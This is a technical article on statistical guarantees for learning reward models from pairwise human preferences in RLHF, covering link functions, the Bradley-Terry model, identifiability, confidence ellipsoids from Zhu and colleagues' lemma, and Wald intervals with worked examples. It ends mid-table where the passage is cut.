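# Statistical guarantees for learning reward functions from pairwise human preferences

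## What do pairwise labels reveal about a reward, and what does the link function add?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models and other automated systems on people's judgements of their outputs. People compare two outputs and choose the one they prefer. A statistical model converts many such choices into a numerical score, called the reward, and the system then learns to produce outputs with a high score. Nobody observes the reward directly, so it must be inferred from the choices and an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The statistical theory of RLHF concerns how accurately the choices and this assumption determine the reward, and whether a system trained on the estimated reward will also do well by the true reward.

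### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a language model. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people have written, then collect comparisons. For a prompt s, one or more models generate two responses, a and b, and an annotator marks the better one. In one comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning to check a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The label for this comparison is a single bit. Developers accept so little information per comparison because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

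Next comes the reward model r̂(s, a), which is often itself a pretrained language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The final stage trains the policy, meaning the language model viewed as a probability distribution π(a|s) over responses to each prompt. Training aims to maximise, on average over prompts,

E[r̂(s, a)] − τ · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)), with a drawn from π(·|s).

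Here π_ref is a reference policy, typically the fine-tuned model from the start of the pipeline. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref would rarely produce. The parameter τ > 0 controls how strongly departures from the reference are penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is used because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy trained without it can drift towards responses that exploit the model's errors.

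Leaving aside computation, this objective has an exact solution. Set the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, and the result is

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · exp(r̂(s, a)/τ).

Developers only approximate it, commonly with proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits the size of each update. Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses and the reference policy gives the first 1% of the time. If τ = 0.5 and the first response's fitted reward is 2 higher than the second's, the trained policy gives the first response 36% of the time. If the reward model overstates that gap by 1, making it 3, the figure rises to 80%. The penalty reduces the effect of reward errors but doesn't eliminate it. The policy also depends on the size of the reward differences, as well as on which response scores higher. This is a problem because a label records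 only which response won.

### Link functions

The step from "which" to "how much" goes through the link function, an increasing function F that turns a difference in reward into the probability of a label:

P(a preferred to b) = F(r(s, a) − r(s, b)).

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also require a symmetry, which in this notation reads F(−z) = 1 − F(z). Swapping the two responses then swaps the probabilities, and equal rewards give a probability of one half. Three links recur in the literature:

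- logistic: F(z) = σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))
- probit: F(z) = Φ(z), the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal
- linear: F(z) = 1/2 + kz, which only makes sense for |z| ≤ 1/(2k), since beyond that it leaves the interval from 0 to 1.

The units of reward are arbitrary, so comparing the three link functions fairly requires a common scale. The table gives each a slope of 1/4 at zero by dividing the probit's argument by 1.596 and setting k = 1/4.

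| Reward difference | Logistic | Probit (rescaled) | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.623 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.994 | out of range |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9999 | out of range |

The choice of link function hardly matters when reward differences are small. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that fitted logistic and probit models are usually very similar. But the two links differ in the tails. At a difference of 6, the logistic link implies that annotators pick the worse response about 25 times in 10,000, while the probit link implies they do so less than once. The linear link has no tails, and it is mathematically convenient because the expected label is a linear function of the reward, so ordinary linear regression applies. Novoseller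 and colleagues assume it in their theoretical analysis.

The logistic and probit links can both be derived from a model of a noisy judge that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. The judge perceives the quality of each item with an independent error and picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the errors are Gaussian, their difference is too, which gives the probit link. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, which arises as the limit for the largest of many random quantities, the link is logistic. Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1967 rationale for choosing between the links, in which a sensation that averages many small stimuli leads to the probit and one that depends on the strongest stimulus leads to the logistic. It is hard to say which better describes a person comparing two long answers, and RLHF practice does not depend on knowing.

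### The Bradley-Terry model

With the logistic link, the preference model becomes

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(s, a) − r(s, b)))) = e^r(s,a) / (e^r(s,a) + e^r(s,b)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959, so many papers on RLHF call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

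Of the derivations of the Bradley-Terry model that Hamilton and colleagues collect, I. J. Good's from 1955 shows most directly what the model assumes. Good proposed that odds should multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 2 to 1, then they should prefer A to C at 6 to 1. This condition leads to the Bradley-Terry model, whose logistic link therefore predicts that A will be preferred to C 85.7% of the time, even if nobody has labelled that pair. From the same two frequencies, the probit link predicts 86.5% and the linear link 91.7%. An experiment to distinguish the logistic prediction from the probit one would need about 7,000 labels on A and C alone to reduce the standard error to half the gap between them. The choice of link function therefore affects predictions for unobserved comparisons, but within the range of ordinary preferences the data may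 offer little help in making that choice.

### The likelihood, and logistic regression

Take n labelled pairs and let y_i = 1 if the annotator preferred a_i to b_i, and 0 otherwise. Write z_i for the difference r(s_i, a_i) − r(s_i, b_i). If the labels are independent given the pairs, the log-likelihood of a reward function r is

ℓ(r) = Σ_i [ y_i log σ(z_i) + (1 − y_i) log σ(−z_i) ],

and the maximum likelihood estimate is the reward function, within the chosen class, that makes this largest. Reward-model training in RLHF minimises the negative of this quantity. It treats every label as a draw from one common reward, so annotators who disagree with each other appear in it as noise.

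Most of the theory starts from a linear reward, r(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a), where φ is a vector of features and θ the unknown weights. In a language model φ might be the final hidden state, which has 768 coordinates in the small GPT-2 model and 4,096 in LLaMA 7B. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat φ as known and fixed, and acknowledge that in practice training can change it along with θ. Now define the feature difference x = φ(s, a) − φ(s, b). The difference in reward is θᵀa-features minus θᵀb-features, which is just θᵀx, and the log-likelihood becomes

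ℓ(θ) = Σ_i [ y_i log σ(θᵀx_i) + (1 − y_i) log σ(−θᵀx_i) ].

This is logistic regression with x as the covariate and no intercept, because an intercept would represent a preference for whichever response came first. The log-likelihood is concave in θ, so every local maximum is a global one. The guarantees for linear rewards mostly adapt existing statistical theory for such models to feature differences.

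### What no number of labels can determine

Adding a number h(s) to the reward of every response to a prompt s leaves the reward differences within that prompt unchanged, so the probability of every label, and hence the likelihood, stays the same. Labels therefore cannot determine h(s), however many there are. This does not affect the policy, because the factor exp(h(s)/τ) multiplies every response's weight equally in the exact solution above and cancels. However, a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first prompt received the better answer.

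For a linear reward, the same ambiguity means that comparisons can leave θ undetermined along some directions. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The features differ by (0, 1), so comparing the responses gives information only about the second weight. To make θ unique, Zhu and colleagues require its coordinates to sum to zero. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues use the same convention in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), where each coordinate of θ is the quality of one item. There, the convention removes exactly the constant that comparisons cannot determine, provided that a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. The convention is less natural with general features. The labels then leave θ undetermined along every direction u with uᵀx = 0 for the feature difference x of every labelled pair, and these directions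 need not be related to the sum of the coordinates.

Pairwise labels do not determine the scale of the reward unless we fix how noisy the annotators are. A more general logistic link is σ(z/c), where the temperature c measures that noise. Doubling both the rewards and c leaves all label probabilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from the data whether the rewards are large and the annotators noisy, or the rewards small and the annotators careful. Zhu and colleagues set c = 1, and RLHF practice does the same implicitly by using σ without a temperature. This choice fixes the unit of reward, so that a difference of 1 means odds of e to 1, or a 73% preference. If annotators became half as noisy, the fitted rewards would double. This would not affect a greedy policy, which always gives the highest-scoring response, but it would change the solution to the penalised objective, which depends on the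 ratio r̂/τ. A value of τ that suited the noisier annotators would be too small for the less noisy ones.

### Why noise helps

A noiseless annotator, who always picks the response with the higher reward, produces the same labels for three responses with true rewards 0, 1 and 10 as for three with rewards 0, 9 and 10. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers the middle response to the worst 73% of the time for the first set and 99.99% of the time for the second, so repeated labels distinguish the two sets.

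The sizes of reward differences matter whenever outcomes are uncertain. An even chance of the best or worst of three responses is better than the middle one for certain if the rewards are 0, 1 and 10 (an average of 5 against 1), but worse if they are 0, 9 and 10 (5 against 9). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. With unlimited data, comparisons with logistic noise reveal the sizes of reward differences (cardinal information), while noiseless comparisons reveal only an order, which is not enough to find the best policy in an environment with chance in it. Fitting the logistic model doesn't recover these sizes either if some θ agrees with every label, because doubling θ then always raises the likelihood and the fitted scale grows without limit unless the analyst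 bounds θ.

Skalse and colleagues add that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018), an economics paper, shows that without any assumption on the noise, choice frequencies do not reveal even the sign of a preference. Suppose x has a true utility 1 below that of y, and the noise in the difference is +2 with probability 3/4 and −6 with probability 1/4. The noise averages zero, but the person picks x three times out of four. Assuming symmetric noise rules this out, so a majority for x then means that x has the higher utility. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, choices rank even options that nobody compared directly. When z beats y more often than it beats x, x is better than y. Turning a frequency into a numerical utility difference, as reward models do, also requires specifying the distribution.

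*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) holds that binary choices convey only the direction of a preference. This is true of a single label, but the size of a preference shows up in how often annotators choose each option. One or two labels per pair are too few to estimate that frequency from the pair alone, so the reward model has to pool labels across pairs with similar features. The sizes it estimates therefore depend on the feature map as well as the link. *ResponseRank* proposes adding outside evidence of strength, such as how quickly the annotator responded. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, this matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with 61 to 83% of the data. A gain of that order suggests that the labels do contain information about size, but spread thinly across them.

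### The information in one label

Fisher information measures how dilute. It is the covariance matrix of the gradient of the log-likelihood at the true parameter, and its inverse is a floor under the variance of any unbiased estimate. For one label with feature difference x, write p = σ(θᵀx) for the probability that y = 1. The logistic function satisfies σ' = σ(1 − σ), and with this the gradient of the log-likelihood simplifies to

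(y − p) x.

The label pushes the estimate along x, by an amount equal to the gap between what happened and what the model expected. The average push at the true θ is zero. Its covariance is E[(y − p)²] x xᵀ, and since y is a coin flip with probability p, the expectation is p(1 − p). Hence

I(θ) = p(1 − p) x xᵀ = σ'(θᵀx) x xᵀ.

Because of the matrix x xᵀ, a label gives information about θ only along the direction x, and two responses with identical features give none. The factor σ'(θᵀx) determines how much information there is, and it equals the variance of the label. It is largest, at 0.25, when the two responses are equally good. It falls to 0.197 at a reward difference of 1 and to 0.018 at a difference of 4, because the annotator's choice is then almost certain.

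A hundred labels on one pair with a true reward difference of 1 give a standard error of about 0.23 for the estimated difference. If 73 of the 100 labels favour the first response, the estimate is log(73/27), or 0.99. With a true difference of 4, the same number of labels gives a standard error of about 0.75.

For a general link, the scalar factor is F'(z)²/(F(z)(1 − F(z))). Under the linear link, this factor rises as the difference grows. Information about large differences is therefore scarce because of the logistic link's shape, not because the labels are binary.

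Let Σ be the design covariance, the average of x xᵀ over the labelled pairs, and let γ be the slope floor, the smallest value of σ' over the reward differences that the analyst allows. Information from independent labels is additive, so the total from n labels lies between nγΣ and nΣ/4. Σ depends only on which pairs the annotators saw, and it gives a natural measure of error in θ. For an error vector u, define ‖u‖_Σ = √(uᵀΣu). Its square is the average squared error in the reward difference, (uᵀx)², over the labelled pairs.

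### Three kinds of guarantee

A theorem about learning from preferences may promise any of three things, and they are easy to confuse.

A confidence set for the reward is a set of parameters, computed from the data, that contains the true θ with probability at least 1 − δ. Zhu and colleagues use an ellipsoid around the maximum likelihood estimate, essentially all θ within a certain distance of it in the Σ norm. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where many labelled pairs provide information and wide in the others.

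A confidence set for θ also gives a bound on the error in the predicted preference probabilities, σ(θ̂ᵀx). The slope of the logistic function is never above 1/4, so an error in a reward difference produces at most a quarter of that error in the probability. If ‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ is 0.4, for example, the root-mean-square error in the predicted probabilities over the labelled pairs is at most 0.1. Shah and colleagues give this link between the design norm and prediction as a reason for using the norm. However, a small error in the probabilities doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward. Reward differences of 6 and 10 give probabilities of 0.9975 and 0.99995, which almost no test set could distinguish. A reward model's performance on held-out labels is therefore evidence about probabilities on pairs like those in the data, but much weaker evidence about the reward.

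Suboptimality is the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned policy. A bound on it is presumably the guarantee that users of RLHF care about. Good estimation in the Σ norm does not provide this guarantee, because the policy may choose responses that the labelled pairs give little information about. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the greedy policy on the maximum likelihood reward has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 for any number of labels above one, even though their confidence bound holds throughout. A policy can also be better than its reward model. If θ̂ is exactly twice the true θ, the greedy policy is optimal, even though the predicted probabilities are too extreme and the confidence set may well exclude θ̂.

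## How does the likelihood yield a confidence set for a linear reward?

The maximum likelihood estimate maximizes the log-likelihood, and how quickly the log-likelihood falls away from that estimate determines which other weights remain plausible. A confidence set requires guarantees that the log-likelihood falls quickly enough and that randomness in the labels has not moved the estimate far from the true weights. Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues combines both guarantees in one inequality.

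### The lemma and its assumptions

Write θ* for the true weights and θ̂ for the maximum likelihood estimate, and let A = Σ + λI, where λ ≥ 0 is a number that the analyst picks and I is the identity matrix. The assumptions are these:

- The feature vectors φ(s, a) are known and fixed, and none is longer than L.
- θ* lies in the set Θ_B of weight vectors that are no longer than B and whose coordinates sum to zero. The estimate θ̂ maximises the likelihood over the same set.
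- Given the pairs, the labels are independent, and each follows the Bradley-Terry model with weights θ*.

Then for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_A ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ).

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of labels, γ is the lower bound on the slope of the logistic link, and C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The confidence set contains every θ in Θ_B within this distance of θ̂, so it is the part of an ellipsoid that lies inside Θ_B. The probability is over the labels, with the pairs held fixed. If annotators relabelled the same pairs many times and the analyst recomputed the confidence set each time, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the sets would contain θ*. The guarantee holds for any rule for choosing the pairs that does not depend on the labels.

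The published statement has a slip in γ. Zhu and colleagues define it there as 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), which is the slope of the logistic function at LB. But two feature vectors of length L can differ by a vector of length 2L, so the reward difference θᵀx can be as large as 2LB. Their proof uses this larger range and obtains

γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

Their appendix on nonlinear rewards, which includes the linear reward as a special case, also has 2LB, and we use the resulting γ below. With LB = 2, this lowers γ from 0.105 to 0.018 and makes the ellipsoid about six times as wide. No constant C could absorb the difference for all problems, because it grows like e^(LB). The narrower ellipsoid might still be valid, but the proof does not establish that it is.

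### The curvature of the loss

The proof works with the average loss f(θ) = −ℓ(θ)/n, whose first two derivatives are

∇f(θ) = −(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − σ(θᵀx_i)) x_i,

∇²f(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i σ'(θᵀx_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

Because the link is logistic, the second derivative (the Hessian) does not depend on the labels. The curvature at a given θ is therefore not random once the pairs are fixed.

For every θ in Θ_B the reward differences θᵀx_i lie between −2LB and 2LB. The slope σ' is smallest at the ends of that range, where it equals γ. So for any vector u,

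uᵀ ∇²f(θ) u ≥ γ uᵀΣu = γ‖u‖²_Σ.

Let Δ = θ̂ − θ* be the error and g = ∇f(θ*) the gradient of the loss at the truth. Both θ̂ and θ* belong to Θ_B, which is convex, so the whole segment between them does too, and the curvature bound holds all along it. Taylor's theorem then gives

f(θ̂) ≥ f(θ*) + gᵀΔ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ.

### The basic inequality

Because θ̂ minimises the loss over a set that contains θ*, we know that f(θ̂) ≤ f(θ*). Substituting this into the previous line leaves

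(γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −gᵀΔ.

An error of size Δ costs at least the amount on the left in likelihood, and only the noise in the labels, which enters through g, can pay for it. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the right-hand side is at most G‖Δ‖_A, where G = √(gᵀA⁻¹g) measures the gradient in the norm dual to the A norm. Bounding the error has become a matter of bounding G. (Zhu and colleagues leave out the factor of 1/2 from Taylor's theorem, which changes only C.)

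### Concentration of the gradient

Let v_i = y_i − σ(θ*ᵀx_i), the difference between a label and its true probability, and let X be the matrix whose rows are the x_i. The gradient at the truth is −Xᵀv/n, and therefore

G² = vᵀMv, where M = X A⁻¹ Xᵀ / n².

This is a quadratic form in the noise. The v_i are independent, and each has mean zero because the link is correct. If s_1, …, s_d are the eigenvalues of Σ, then the non-zero eigenvalues of M are s_j/(n(s_j + λ)) for each s_j > 0. The largest eigenvalue of M is therefore at most 1/n, so the trace of M is at most d/n and the trace of M² is at most d/n². Each label has variance at most 1/4, so the mean of G² is at most d/(4n).

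A confidence set needs a bound that holds with high probability, and for this Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, supply the tool. Call the noise κ-subgaussian if E[exp(αᵀv)] ≤ exp(κ²‖α‖²/2) for every vector α, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation κ. Then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

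vᵀMv ≤ κ² ( tr(M) + 2√(tr(M²) t) + 2‖M‖t ),

where ‖M‖ is the largest eigenvalue. Zhu and colleagues take κ = 1, since no v_i is larger than 1 in absolute value. One can do better. Each v_i takes one of two values that are exactly 1 apart, and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded variables, then allows κ = 1/2. With t = log(1/δ),

G² ≤ (d + 2√(dt) + 2t)/(4n).

Hsu and colleagues obtain the same expression in d and t for least squares in ordinary linear regression. The binary labels are therefore no harder to control than other bounded noise. The extra error from preference data comes from dividing by γ in the final step.

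When d is large, it matters whether t is added to d or multiplied by it. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the squared error uses the sum d + t, whereas the theorem they generalise, Shah and colleagues' result for one score per item, uses the product dt. With 768 features and δ = 0.05, the sum is 771 and the product is about 2,300.

### Solving for the error

The basic inequality has ‖Δ‖_Σ on the left and ‖Δ‖_A on the right. To make them match, add (γ/2)λ‖Δ‖² to both sides. Two vectors of length at most B are at most 2B apart, so the added term is at most 2γλB². After multiplying by 2/γ,

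‖Δ‖²_A ≤ (2G/γ) ‖Δ‖_A + 4λB².

A non-negative number u with u² ≤ pu + q² can be no larger than p + q. Hence

‖Δ‖_A ≤ 2G/γ + 2B√λ.

Inserting the bound on G and squaring gives the lemma. Zhu and colleagues do not compute C, but the steps above yield C = √8, or about 2.8. When λ = 0 is allowed, the bound is simpler and slightly sharper:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (1/γ) · √( (d + 2√(dt) + 2t)/n ).

In practice, training does not minimise the loss exactly. Zhu and colleagues note that if training stops with a loss within ε of the minimum, the argument still works with an extra ε in the basic inequality. This adds at most √(2ε/γ) to the error. With γ = 0.105, a loss 0.001 above the minimum can add 0.14, so a small γ makes the guarantee sensitive to incomplete training as well as to noise.

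The bound improves if θ̂ is an exact minimiser. Since θ̂ then minimises a convex function over a convex set, moving from θ̂ towards θ* cannot decrease the loss to first order, so ∇f(θ̂)ᵀΔ ≤ 0. The curvature bound also implies that (∇f(θ̂) − g)ᵀΔ ≥ γ‖Δ‖²_Σ. Combining the two gives γ‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −gᵀΔ, which is the basic inequality without the 1/2, so the radius halves when λ = 0.

### The role of λ

A bound in the Σ norm does not limit the error along directions that the labels leave undetermined. Adding λI makes A invertible and the ellipsoid finite. The limit on the error in those directions comes only from the assumption that θ* has norm at most B.

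Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the square root equal. With this choice and C = √8, the radius of the ellipsoid is 4B√λ. Its half-width along a unit direction about which the labels give no information is the radius divided by √λ, or 4B. But θ̂ and θ* both lie in Θ_B, so they can't be more than 2B apart in any direction, and the ellipsoid adds nothing to that assumed bound here. A smaller λ makes the half-width larger, and a larger λ never brings it below CB, or about 2.8B.

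Setting λ = 0 is valid if Σ is invertible or if every θ in Θ_B is orthogonal to the directions that the labels leave undetermined. The sum-to-zero condition guarantees this orthogonality when each item has its own score and a chain of comparisons connects every pair of items. The rest of the proof does not use the sum-to-zero condition.

The d in the bound is often too large. The proof also works if d is replaced by the effective dimension, which is the sum of s_j/(s_j + λ) over the eigenvalues s_j of M. Directions with eigenvalues much smaller than λ add almost nothing to this sum. A language model may supply 4,096 features, but if the labelled pairs differ mainly along a few hundred directions, the effective dimension could be closer to a few hundred.

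### Which other links the proof covers

For a general link F, a pair with reward difference z contributes −log F(z) to the loss if the annotator chose the first response and −log F(−z) otherwise. The proof needs both functions to have a second derivative above some positive constant over the allowed range of z, so that the loss is curved whichever response the annotator chose. Shah and colleagues call this strong log-concavity. They also require F(−z) = 1 − F(z), so a single condition on F covers both cases. For the logistic link, the second derivative of −log σ is σ', so the constant is the lower bound γ on the slope. For other links, the curvature constant replaces γ.

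The proof also needs bounded noise in the gradient. Each label contributes a multiple of x to the gradient of the log-likelihood, with coefficient F'(z)/F(z) if the first response wins and −F'(z)/(1 − F(z)) if it loses. The coefficient averages zero under any correct link, but its maximum size depends on the link. With the logistic link, the size never exceeds 1. With the probit link, it grows as the observed outcome becomes less likely, reaching about 2.4 when a response that is worse by 2 units wins and about 4.2 when the gap is 4 units. The proof still covers the probit link, which is strongly log-concave over any bounded range, but the bound on rewards then has to limit the noise as well as guarantee curvature. Under the linear link, −log F has second derivative k²/F², which is at least k², but the coefficient k/F grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The analyst therefore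 has to keep the rewards strictly inside the range where the link gives valid probabilities.

The proof does not cover every plausible link function. Suppose an annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model but presses the wrong button 5% of the time, so that F(z) = 0.05 + 0.9σ(z). For reward differences above about 1.5, −log F(−z) is concave rather than convex, because a mistaken press is then a good explanation of a surprising label, and the label gives less reason to revise the reward. The log-likelihood therefore need not be concave, and the lower bound on the Hessian fails.

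### From the ellipsoid to an interval

Users of a reward model want to know about particular responses, and a bound on a weighted norm of θ̂ − θ* does not tell them much directly. Take two responses with feature difference c, which nobody need have compared, and let β be the radius of the ellipsoid. Over all θ with ‖θ̂ − θ‖_A ≤ β, the reward difference cᵀθ fills the interval

cᵀθ̂ ± β √(cᵀA⁻¹c).

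Cauchy-Schwarz shows that it can't leave this interval, and two points on the surface of the ellipsoid reach the ends.

The ellipsoid contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ, and whenever it does, the intervals for all c are correct simultaneously. An analyst may therefore look at the fitted reward before choosing which responses to compare. This matters in RLHF because training a policy amounts to searching for responses with a high fitted reward, and an interval valid only for a pair chosen in advance would have no guarantee for a pair found by that search. A pessimistic policy, for example, ranks its options by the lower ends of such intervals.

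The logistic function σ is increasing, so applying it to both ends of the interval for cᵀθ gives an interval for the preference probability with the same guarantee. This new interval is usually asymmetric around σ(cᵀθ̂) because σ flattens towards 0 and 1.

*RewardUQ* (2026), which presents a common framework for reward models with uncertainty estimates, computes an interval for each response's reward and uses these intervals to bound the preference probability. If nothing is known about how the errors in the two rewards are related, the safe approach is to compare the lower end of one interval with the upper end of the other. This can make the bounds much wider than necessary. In the earlier example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the undetermined first weight affects both rewards but cancels from their difference, so an interval computed directly for the difference excludes that source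 of uncertainty.

### Wald intervals

Classical statistics offers a different interval, named after Abraham Wald. Let H be the Hessian of the loss at the estimate,

H = (1/n) Σ_i σ'(θ̂ᵀx_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

As n grows with the number of features fixed, and provided that the labelled pairs inform every direction, the distribution of √n(θ̂ − θ*) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero, and H⁻¹ estimates its covariance. Liu and colleagues describe how this leads to intervals for differences in reward. At the 95% level the interval is

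cᵀθ̂ ± 1.96 √(cᵀH⁻¹c / n).

Every quantity in the formula can be computed from the data, and the formula does not involve L, B or γ. It uses the slope of the logistic function at each pair's estimated reward difference, whereas the lemma uses the smallest slope that the assumptions allow.

The Wald interval covers one difference, chosen in advance. To cover all differences at once, the analyst replaces 1.96 with the square root of the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) builds a joint confidence ellipsoid this way. With two features the multiplier is 2.45, and with 4,096 it is about 65, which makes the intervals 33 times as wide as those for a single difference. The √d in the lemma has the same origin. If only a limited number of differences matter, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted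 error probability among them, gives much narrower intervals. For 1,000 differences chosen in advance, the multiplier is 4.06, regardless of the number of features.

The Wald interval's 95% coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of large n. No theorem behind the formula gives the coverage for a particular n, and it can be well below 95%. Suppose annotators give 100 labels to one pair whose true reward difference is 4. The probability that they prefer the better response every time is 0.982^100, or about 16%. In those cases the unrestricted maximum likelihood estimate is infinite and the formula produces no interval. Lemma 3.1 still holds for such data, because it concerns an estimate confined to Θ_B, but its interval is too wide to be useful here. Even if the analyst correctly assumes that the difference is at most 4 in absolute value, the λ = 0 bound has a half-width of about 18.

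Theory has narrowed this gap for the older problem of scoring a fixed list of items. *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2021) derives expansions of the maximum likelihood estimate that hold at finite sample sizes, even when each item is compared with only a small share of the others. It uses these expansions to obtain central limit theorems and confidence intervals for an item's rank. RLHF has no fixed list, since a language model produces new responses to every prompt, so one would have to redo the analysis for general features.

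A Wald interval also ignores any source of variation that the likelihood omits. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models differences among people with additional parameters, estimated jointly with the reward. The joint estimate is asymptotically normal, and the reward's variance has an extra term for these differences, which widens the interval. An analyst who fits one common reward to such people and applies the formula above omits that term. Liu and colleagues regard valid inference with adaptively collected comparisons and varied annotators as largely an open problem.

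### An example with two features

Suppose a reward depends on two features, with true weights θ* = (1, 1). Annotators label 900 pairs in which the responses differ by one unit of the first feature only, so x = (1, 0), and 100 pairs that differ by one unit of the second only, so x = (0, 1). In every pair, the better response has a reward higher by 1 and wins with probability 0.731. Suppose it wins 658 of the 900 comparisons and 73 of the 100, close to the expected counts. The estimate is then (1.00, 0.99), which we round to (1, 1).

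The slope of the logistic function at 1 is 0.197. H is therefore diagonal, with entries 0.9 × 0.197 and 0.1 × 0.197, and the standard errors of the two weights are

1/√(900 × 0.197) = 0.075 and 1/√(100 × 0.197) = 0.226.

Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives 95% Wald half-widths of 0.15 and 0.44. For two responses that differ by one unit of the second feature, the 95% interval is 0.56 to 1.44 for the reward difference and 0.64 to 0.81 for the preference probability. For a one-unit difference in the first feature, the interval for the probability is 0.70 to 0.76.

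The formula also applies to comparisons that no annotator made. If one response scores one unit higher on the first feature and one unit lower on the second, then c = (1, −1). The estimated difference is zero, and its standard error is √(0.075² + 0.226²) = 0.238. The preference probability is between 0.39 and 0.61. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the second feature, so more labels on the first would hardly reduce it.

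For the lemma the analyst has to commit to L and B. Let the feature vectors have length at most 1/2, which allows differences of length 1, and take B = 2, which is safe because θ* has length 1.41. The weights do not sum to zero, but Σ is invertible, so that condition is unnecessary and λ can be 0. The largest possible reward difference is 2LB = 2 and γ = 0.105. With d = 2 and δ = 0.05 the radius is

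(1/0.105) · √(12.9/1000) = 1.08.

Dividing by √0.9 and √0.1 gives half-widths of 1.14 and 3.42 for the two weights.

| 95% interval | Half-width, first weight | Half-width, second weight | Preference probability, second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, one difference | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Wald, all differences at once | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.61 to 0.83 |
| Lemma with λ = 0, exact minimiser | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
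| Lemma with λ = 0, basic inequality | 1.14 | 3.42 | 0.08 to 0.99 |

The last interval for the second feature adds nothing to the assumption that θ* has length at most 2, which already puts the preference probability between 0.12 and 0.88 without any labels. The suggested value of λ would be 0.113 here, which is larger than the 0.1 that the second feature contributes to Σ, so the assumption on B would weigh more than the labels in that direction.

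The intervals in the last row are 7.7 times as wide as the Wald intervals for a single difference, and this ratio is the product of five factors. Comparing losses instead of gradients contributes a factor of 2, which the exact-minimiser argument removes. Covering all differences at once contributes 1.25, and the tail inequality, which has to hold for every sample size, contributes 1.47. Replacing the actual standard deviation of a label, 0.443, with its upper limit of 0.5 contributes 1.13. The remaining factor of 1.87 is the ratio of the true slope, 0.197, to the slope floor of 0.105.

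That last ratio is modest only because B was close to the true length of θ*. A more cautious analyst might set B = 4, which allows reward differences of up to 4 and lowers γ to 0.018. The half-widths in the last row then grow to 6.8 and 20, while the labels, the estimate and the Wald intervals stay the same. The growth comes from the factor 1/γ², which sharper confidence sets avoid by weighting each labelled pair by its own slope, as H does.

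## Why do large reward gaps make rewards hard to estimate?

The slope floor γ falls exponentially as the allowed reward range grows, so the factor of 1/γ² in the previous section's bound on squared error grows exponentially. Part of this factor is there because the labels lack information. The rest comes from the proof, and sharper confidence sets remove it.

### One pair, labelled many times

For the logistic link, the slope at a reward difference z is

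σ'(z) = e^(−|z|) / (1 + e^(−|z|))².

The derivative σ'(z) always lies between e^(−|z|)/4 and e^(−|z|), and when |z| > 4 it is within 4% of e^(−|z|). If annotators label one pair n times, the estimated reward difference has a standard error of about 1/√(nσ'(z)), so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100/σ'(z) labels. A label is an upset if it favours the worse response.

| Reward difference | Chance of an upset | Slope σ'(z) | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 | Expected upsets among them |
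|---|---|---|---|---|
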